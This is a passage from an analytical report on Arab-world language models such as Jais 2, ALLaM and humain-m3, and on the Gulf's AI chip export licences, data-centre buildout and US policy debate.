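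The lead is also over rather old models. Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 both date from 2024, and the comparison includes no closed models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scores 28.6 percent, close to what guessing would give, so the test set-up probably doesn't suit models that reason before they answer. Jais 2 also leads on AraGen, where a language model grades written answers, scoring 70.7 to Qwen2.5-72B's 62.6. But the 279 questions in the version used are now public, so models could have seen them in training.

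The developers did include closed models in their translation tests, which measure how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. Across six collections, the 8-billion-parameter Jais 2 averages 25.5, almost level with GPT-5 at 26.4 and behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 30.1. That is very good for such a small model. In a separate test of translation into dialects, the 70-billion-parameter version beat every open rival, but the developers say it only "approaches" the closed frontier models in many cases. General models from the United States still did better on dialects, even though local text and local speakers should help most there.

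TII's Falcon-H1 Arabic, from January 2026, can take in up to 256,000 tokens at once, compared with 8,192 for Jais 2. It outperforms many other Arabic models, according to Middle East AI News' *TII unveils new Falcon models; SDAIA building 480MW data centre* (2026).

### ALLaM, from Llama 2 to HUMAIN Chat

Saudi Arabia began by adapting an American model. SDAIA took Llama 2 in three sizes, added Arabic tokens to its vocabulary, and continued training on a mixture of 45 percent Arabic and 55 percent English and code. It set each new token's starting value to the average of the older tokens that spelled the same word, which made learning much faster. Meta had trained the models on 2 trillion tokens. SDAIA trained the two smaller ones on another 1.2 trillion and the 70B model on another 600 billion, about 23 percent of the 70B model's total.

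SDAIA then trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch, which showed that a team in Riyadh could do so at a small scale in 2024. SDAIA's *ALLaM 2 7b instruct* uses the name ALLaM-1 for models that continue from an open base and ALLaM-2 for models trained from scratch. The ALLaM-2 7B model did better than the ALLaM-1 7B model, but it was also trained on 5.2 trillion tokens rather than 3.2 trillion, so the comparison doesn't show that training from scratch is the better method.

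HUMAIN was founded in May 2025 and took over ALLaM at that time. Later that year it launched HUMAIN Chat, which runs on a 34-billion-parameter version of the model. HUMAIN calls the model "Built in Saudi Arabia by Saudis". Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN Chat goes live powered by ALLaM 34B LLM* reports that HUMAIN trained it from scratch with SDAIA, while *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* credits the model to SDAIA and the chat service to HUMAIN. Since HUMAIN was only a few months old, SDAIA's researchers probably did most of the work. Either way, the model counts as home-trained, which puts it in a stronger category than the Llama-based versions.

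The evidence for ALLaM 34B's quality is thin. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, ranked it first on MMLU among Arabic models built in the Arab world, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi's HUMAIN Launches HUMAIN Chat Powered by New ALLaM 34B Arabic LLM*. That comparison excludes every frontier model. The *UI-Level Evaluation* is more independent but very small. HUMAIN had released neither the weights nor a developer interface, so the evaluation used the chat page to collect five answers to each of 23 prompts. Other language models graded the 115 answers and gave high marks for dialects, reasoning and safety. The test covered only HUMAIN Chat, so it can't show whether ChatGPT would have done better.

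### humain-m3 and the two-point lead

In September 2026 HUMAIN presented humain-m3, the much larger Arabic model it had commissioned from China's MiniMax. Its base, MiniMax-M3, is a mixture-of-experts model with 428 billion parameters. The Arabic version came out three months after the base model.

Accounts differ on what kind of training MiniMax added to the Chinese base model. In its announcement, HUMAIN describes the model as "further pre-trained" on Arabic text. 孙 (2026), in *沙特HUMAIN基于MiniMax M3推出阿拉伯语大模型*, a report for Shanghai Securities News, calls the Arabic stage post-training, and Wallstreetcn uses both descriptions. HUMAIN's wording is more exact. A trillion tokens of ordinary text is far more than developers normally use to teach a model to follow instructions, and HUMAIN stated that safety training and alignment, which are typical post-training steps, were still to come. The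 Arabic stage was continued pre-training, the method SDAIA had used on Llama 2. It is post-training only in the broad sense of any later training of a finished base model.

The Arabic stage also took fairly little compute. Training a model with 23 billion active parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a seventh of the compute for Jais 2 70B and a twentieth of that for K2 Horizon.

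HUMAIN reports that humain-m3 averaged 89.37 percent on seven public Arabic tests, 9.03 points above the base model, and came first on five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.30 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 87.34 percent. These are HUMAIN's own figures, and because the tests are public, a trillion tokens of Arabic text could easily contain some of the questions.

Taken at face value, the scores show that training on Arabic text improves a model's Arabic. MiniMax's base model got about 20 percent of the questions wrong and humain-m3 about 11 percent, so the added training removed almost half of the errors. But about seven of those nine points only brought the model level with two general models that OpenAI and Anthropic had built for customers worldwide, and the other two put it ahead. Claude Fable 5.1 ranked above both of those models on general tests that week, so neither was the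 strongest available.

Wallstreetcn gives a reason to think such tests understate the value of local knowledge. K-BrowseComp, a set of 400 tasks that Korean researchers wrote, required AI systems to search Korean websites and check evidence there. Frontier models solved only 30 to 46 percent of the tasks that people had verified. An Arabic assistant that has to find the right ministry form may have similar trouble. But such tasks can be hard in any language, and without an equally difficult English set, the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from Korean.

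The case that Arabic text limits general capability is much weaker. K2 Horizon fell short on English tests of research-level physics, scientific programming and factual recall. For those subjects, a laboratory in Abu Dhabi can use the same public web as one in California. TII showed this in 2023 when it built RefinedWeb, the English web collection used to train Falcon. Bari and colleagues list RefinedWeb among the high-quality English sources available to them. Leading companies also have private data, such as records of how people use their products. A Gulf laboratory with few users would lack those records, and more Arabic text wouldn't make up for them.

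### Researchers, at home and abroad

A shortage of researchers is the more plausible limit, though it is harder to measure. Author lists give some idea of who does the work. The first Jais paper lists 31 authors, 24 from Inception or MBZUAI and seven from Cerebras, so the American company contributed expertise as well as machines. The ALLaM paper lists 25, all from SDAIA's National Center for AI in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia had a model-building team by 2024, but the largest model that team had trained from scratch was about a tenth the size of Jais 2 70B.

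Keeping people may be as hard as finding them. Julien Launay and Baptiste Pannier, who co-wrote the Falcon paper, co-founded Adaptive ML in 2023. Guilherme Penedo, first author on the RefinedWeb paper, moved to Hugging Face and worked on open web data there. A few departures are normal in a field where everyone is hiring, but a national programme that depends on a small group can lose much of its experience when a few people leave. The UAE is particularly exposed because it relies on expatriates, and the war with Iran gives them another reason to work elsewhere.

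MBZUAI has responded to the shortage of local researchers by hiring people where they already live. It set up IFM in May 2025 with offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. MBZUAI (2026) says this arrangement keeps frontier development in the UAE "while drawing talent from the world's leading AI centers". The approach has worked quickly, with IFM releasing K2 Horizon 16 months after it was set up. This is the region's best evidence that money can overcome a lack of local talent.

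The same arrangement also supports the sceptics. If Abu Dhabi could attract enough senior researchers, it would have less need for a laboratory in California. Staff in California can change employers without moving house, and they live under American law. MBZUAI gives no headcount for its three offices, so outsiders cannot tell how much of K2 Horizon the Abu Dhabi team could have built alone. The university is also training 80,000 federal employees as "agentic AI experts". That may greatly help the government use AI, but working with agents is a different skill from designing and training a frontier model.

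Saudi Arabia has relied even more on outsiders. HUMAIN already had ALLaM, but it went to three foreign developers in about three months. In July 2026 it agreed to develop Arabic models with Cohere. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models* describes the deal as HUMAIN's first significant partnership with a language-model developer. HUMAIN will also dedicate at least 50 megawatts of computing to Cohere's models from late 2027, according to Semafor. In August it announced a collaboration with the French company Mistral, worth hundreds of millions of euros. Mistral (2026) lists cybersecurity and voice as the first areas of work, and the two companies also plan frontier models that are strong in Arabic. The MiniMax model followed in September.

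Wallstreetcn's explanation is that Saudi Arabia has capital, energy and political backing, but needs time to build up model teams and training experience. Impatience could explain the choice equally well. A three-month project that produces a better Arabic model is attractive even to a company that could do the work itself in two years, and Middle East AI News (2026) reports that HUMAIN is continuing its own work on ALLaM. A capable laboratory also doesn't take decades to build. MiniMax was founded in early 2022, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3* (2026), barely a year before the first Falcon was released.

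But MiniMax spent those years training one model after another, and engineers learn this work mainly by doing it. Wallstreetcn reports that local teams contributed language data and training resources to humain-m3, but HUMAIN's announcement doesn't mention any Saudi role in the training itself. If MiniMax's engineers did nearly all of the training, Saudi Arabia gained a good Arabic model but very little of the experience it would need to build the next one.

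## Chips, export licences and American partners

The UAE and Saudi Arabia can pay for computing power, but neither makes advanced AI chips. Nvidia, the leading supplier, can ship its best chips there only with an export licence, which is permission from the US government to supply a named buyer, usually with conditions. Press reports on the Gulf's chip deals mix up four quantities: the chips announced by governments and companies, those licensed by the US, those delivered, and those a Gulf laboratory can use to train a model.

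| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5-gigawatt campus; reportedly up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year | Up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them in the US |
| Licensed to the main national company | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent (G42) | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent (HUMAIN) |
| Reported as delivered or running | A first batch of undisclosed size; about 2,000 chips at another company, Aleria | Roughly 470 chips in HUMAIN's Nvidia cloud |
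| Available to local laboratories for training | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### From announcement to delivery

The largest figures date from President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025 and the months after it. In Abu Dhabi, the US and UAE governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus that G42 would build. According to Gulf Today (2025), the first part was expected to open in 2026, probably with 100,000 Nvidia chips. EnterpriseAM cites earlier reports that the UAE might receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until 2027, with a fifth of them going to G42.

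Nvidia and HUMAIN announced plans for up to 500 megawatts of data centres in Saudi Arabia over five years, starting with 18,000 chips. By November 2025, HUMAIN planned to use up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States within three years (HUMAIN, 2025). It had also agreed to use chips from two of Nvidia's rivals, AMD's for 500 megawatts of computing and Qualcomm's for 200, according to Fortune (2025).

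In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorised G42 and HUMAIN to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, dates the decision to 19 November 2025 and confirms that the limit applies to each company separately. HUMAIN's licence therefore covers about 6 percent of the 600,000 chips it announced the same day, although those planned for the United States need no export licence.

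G42's licence is also too small for the first stage of its own campus. If 200 megawatts can power 100,000 chips, the 35,000 covered by the licence need about 70 megawatts. The remaining chips would need later licences or licences held by American companies.

Deliveries began slowly. On 8 May 2026 Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, announced that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived. Neither the UAE Embassy's *Ambassador Al Otaiba Delivers Remarks at SCSP AI+ Expo* (2026) nor The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) gives the number of chips or names the recipient. EnterpriseAM reports that the first approved exports were for US-linked data infrastructure and that none were for G42.

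Aleria, another Abu Dhabi company and an affiliate of a holding company that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, signed a large agreement with Nvidia in March. The 16,000 chips in the headline of CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) are for a data centre in the United States, which will start with 8,640, although the article makes them sound like the UAE's biggest cluster. In the UAE, Aleria has 28 racks of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system, with 72 chips each, or about 2,000 in all, and says they are already running.

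HUMAIN's reported capacity is smaller still. Its Nvidia cloud had 1.1 megawatts when it launched on 1 September 2026, according to Ismail (2026). HUMAIN's next batch of similar chips is about 6,000 for 14 megawatts, and at that ratio 1.1 megawatts would power roughly 470 chips. HUMAIN may have other machines, but its larger sites have been delayed. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* describes two 100-megawatt sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, due to open in early 2026. By March, MEA Tech Watch's *Humain Secures 211 Land Plots in Saudi Arabia for Gigawatt-Scale AI Expansion* (2026) said they would open in the second quarter. HUMAIN was then installing 1,024 Qualcomm accelerators, but those are better suited to running models than to training them.

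Power may be part of the problem. In November HUMAIN took out two loans worth up to $667 million from the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026). According to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for chips drawing about 25 megawatts, while up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could eventually support a gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies concludes that Saudi Arabia lacks timely power connections more than it lacks chip announcements. That is plausible, but power lines take years to build, so a sensible company would order them first even if power were not the main shortage.

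### Capacity for American tenants

Most of the planned Emirati capacity is for American companies. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the campus's computing resources as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon. G42 would reportedly get about one-fifth of the chips.

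The wording doesn't rule out training a K2 model on the campus, because an approved provider could still rent capacity to a local laboratory. But OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt, and *UAE Preferred* describes Stargate UAE's computing power as dedicated to US companies.

The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are late by at least one published schedule, UAE Preferred's target of the third quarter of 2026. On 26 October EconoTimes reported that G42 still expected to start in 2026 but had set no date. On 17 November a press release in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) described the first stage as "supposed to be live this year", so it was probably not running by then. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 megawatts in 2026, but the ambassador's speech and all the other accounts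 give 200. Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE* reported no confirmed completion date for the rest of the gigawatt or the wider campus.

The war with Iran has changed the plan for the rest. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that purported to show its location. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

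People familiar with the matter told Reuters that they expect the 5-gigawatt campus to become a network of sites across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). Officials are considering underground buildings, mountain sites for military data, and air defences. The first gigawatt is expected to stay where it is, with extra protection. G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned" but that the project's details were under continuous review.

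Aleria has made a similar change. Its chief executive, Eric Leandri, said the company had considered a single centre but now had to spread its machines out for security (Essaid, 2026, *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*).

Spreading chips across several sites makes little difference to a service that answers users' questions, because each site can work separately. Training is harder to divide, because the chips working on one model have to exchange results constantly. But 35,000 GB300s need only about 70 megawatts, so they would fit on one medium-sized site. The dispersed layout would therefore not be a major obstacle to an Emirati training run, although it would probably make computing more expensive.

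Saudi Arabia is also building for foreign tenants. In November 2025 HUMAIN and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced a joint data centre of about 500 megawatts in the kingdom. Nebius, an Amsterdam-based cloud company, is the first customer for HUMAIN's planned campus at Neom, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

In October 2026 HUMAIN announced up to 84 more megawatts of Nvidia computing, or about 27,000 chips. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of those megawatts are for an unnamed US customer. That would leave HUMAIN with at most 34 megawatts, or about 12,000 chips. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), the first 14 megawatts, about 6,000 Blackwell chips, were due to start arriving in the last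 quarter of 2026. The other 70 megawatts, using Vera Rubin chips, would follow in 2027, with 50 for the US customer and 20 for HUMAIN's own cloud, but they still depend on final agreements.

HUMAIN would also have to share those chips with its customers. Middle East AI News reports that its existing cloud is more than 90 percent utilised, with the Ministry of Commerce among the first users. A model team that wants thousands of chips for three months would be competing with paying customers.

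### How far 35,000 chips would go

A GB300 can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Large training runs lose much of that to communication and waiting, so 35 percent is a reasonable guess at what a competent team would achieve. In 90 days (7.8 million seconds), the full licensed amount would therefore provide:

35,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

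The table applies the same assumptions to models that Gulf institutions have already released. The compute figures come from the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 35,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 34 hours |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 46 hours |
| Jais 2 70B (2025) | 9 × 10²³ | 8 hours |
| K2 Horizon 375B (2026) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 25 hours |

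G42's licence alone would therefore cover about 86 training runs the size of K2 Horizon's in three months. HUMAIN could complete one in about 80 days with its 1.1 megawatts if nobody else were using them. A chip shortage therefore doesn't explain why Saudi Arabia has not trained a model of that size, unless its machines arrived too late or were in use for other work.

The table also shows that the UAE's largest training runs have hardly grown. K2 Horizon took less compute than Falcon 180B had three years earlier. It is a much better model because its mixture-of-experts design gets more out of each operation and because methods and data have improved. But other developers have benefited from the same improvements and have also used far more compute. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released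 in July 2025. Falcon 180B used nearly a fifth of GPT-4's compute, while K2 Horizon used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's.

A 90-day run on G42's full allowance would use about half of Grok 4's total training compute. That would have been close to the frontier in 2025, but would be much further from it now. Epoch AI had found that the compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. If that continued, the largest runs of late 2026 would use around 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and G42's would use about 6 percent of that. This is an extrapolation, and companies may have put more of their computing into other kinds of training. Still, the licences appear to allow enough chips to train a good open-weight model, but not the most expensive closed ones.

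The calculation covers only one successful training run. A laboratory also needs chips for experiments, failed runs, generating synthetic training text, and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than the final training of its released models. If a Gulf laboratory divided its chips the same way, it would need several times as many as the final run requires. Training at lower numerical precision would help, since a GB300 can then perform about twice as many operations a second, but competitors could do the same.

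### The argument in Washington

The Trump administration's case for selling chips to the Gulf is mainly about competition with China. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, argued in 2025 that Gulf states would turn to China's Huawei if Washington rejected them. The Commerce Department said the export licences would promote "continued American AI dominance and global technological leadership". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the licences as a core part of a policy of "Compute Diplomacy" and counts the regulatory precedent among the benefits to the United States.

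The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Fortune (2025) links the country's access to chips to that pledge. Fulfilling it would mean investing about a quarter of the UAE's GDP, which is roughly $540 billion, in America every year. The pledge is therefore hard to take literally, but a much smaller investment would still be attractive to Washington.

Opponents in both parties worry that the chips will end up helping China. In May 2025 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, complained that the deals did not make clear how the Gulf states would keep the chips from Beijing. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called for firmer safeguards.

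The worry has some basis beyond the Chinese ties that led to the 2023 restrictions on the UAE. Fortune reports that Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on defence technology, and that the state oil company Aramco has openly promoted its use of Chinese AI models such as DeepSeek's. Aramco also owns 49 percent of HUMAIN, according to Nexithon Technologies. Less than a year after receiving its licence, HUMAIN commissioned humain-m3 from the Chinese laboratory MiniMax. Buying a model from a Chinese laboratory does not give that laboratory any chips, but it creates the kind of close technical relationship that the critics distrust.

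A Chinese company could benefit from the chips by obtaining them or by using them remotely while they stayed in the Gulf. Sacks has a good answer to the first concern, which is that the chips come in server racks weighing about two tons, so an inspector can visit a data centre and count them. Counting racks does not address remote use, which Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, discussed in testimony to Congress in February 2026. According to The National, he said G42 had agreed to a shared monitoring system that could give American officials "total transparency and assurance" that nobody was improperly using its clusters. If the system works as he described, it answers much of the objection for G42, though not for HUMAIN.

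The UAE has also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to Reuters, and to tighten checks on who uses its computing. Otaiba said in May that the country was "not hedging" and was "all in on American tech". Both companies must meet the Commerce Department's "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which its Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor. The department's statement doesn't list these requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether they restrict which models G42 or HUMAIN may train.

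Members of Congress have proposed legislation on both problems. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have location verification. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to the use of chips over the internet. Both bills would add paperwork, but neither would stop an Emirati university from training a model in the UAE. A future administration could use the same powers more strictly.

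A Gulf state can avoid needing an export licence by keeping its chips in the United States, as Aleria is doing with most of its new ones. This is a practical way to train a model and would suit an institute like IFM, which already has staff in Silicon Valley. But the chips would be entirely under American jurisdiction, which defeats much of the purpose of sovereign AI.

### What American companies want from the Gulf

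OpenAI treats the UAE as a host and a customer, and perhaps soon as a larger investor. It operates Stargate UAE and signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi in early November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reports that the agreements cover uses from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state fund. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, adds that funds in the region were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. If these projects go well, ministries and state companies will rely on OpenAI's models for work that Falcon or K2 might have done.

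Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the finished Stargate UAE cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models, Reuters reports. On present evidence, those models would be American.

Microsoft has the broadest position. It invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE. By November 2025 it had imported Nvidia chips equivalent to more than 21,000 of the older A100s, under licences from the Biden administration. The actual number of chips is smaller. Fortune quotes Microsoft as saying that the chips provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. HUMAIN said that it and Microsoft would also make a Gulf model, ALLaM, available to customers, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Humain Expands Saudi AI Data Centre Project to 250MW With MIS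 Deal*. This is consistent with Microsoft's other business in the Gulf, because a cloud company profits from the computing whichever model its customer chooses.

Nvidia has good reason to encourage national models, because each one needs chips. Marc Domenech, who runs its enterprise business in the region, told Essaid that the war had made customers more interested in sovereign AI. HUMAIN announced in 2025 that it would use Nvidia's Nemotron technology to train HUMAIN Chat. That would make the Saudi service easier to improve, but it would also make it dependent on an American company for more than chips.

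Saudi Arabia both hosts and funds xAI. Vanderbilt, in *HUMAIN's AI Infrastructure Machine*, puts HUMAIN's investment in xAI at $3 billion. That is about ten times the loan HUMAIN obtained in November to buy chips for its own data centres. The investment may earn a good return, but a minority stake gives Saudi engineers no practice in training models.

Anthropic has been more wary of the region. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed building large AI data centres there, but told staff in July 2025 that the company would seek Gulf investment. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, invested in Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. Microsoft's chips also run Anthropic's models for Emirati customers.

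None of these companies appears to treat a Gulf laboratory as a serious rival. OpenAI and xAI are placing their own computing in Gulf data centres, Microsoft is offering to distribute ALLaM, and Nvidia is supplying chips to anyone Washington approves. They would probably be more careful if they expected K2 or ALLaM to take many of their customers. They could be wrong, given how quickly MiniMax grew. For now, the Gulf's largest AI contracts give American companies more places to run their models and more money to develop new ones.
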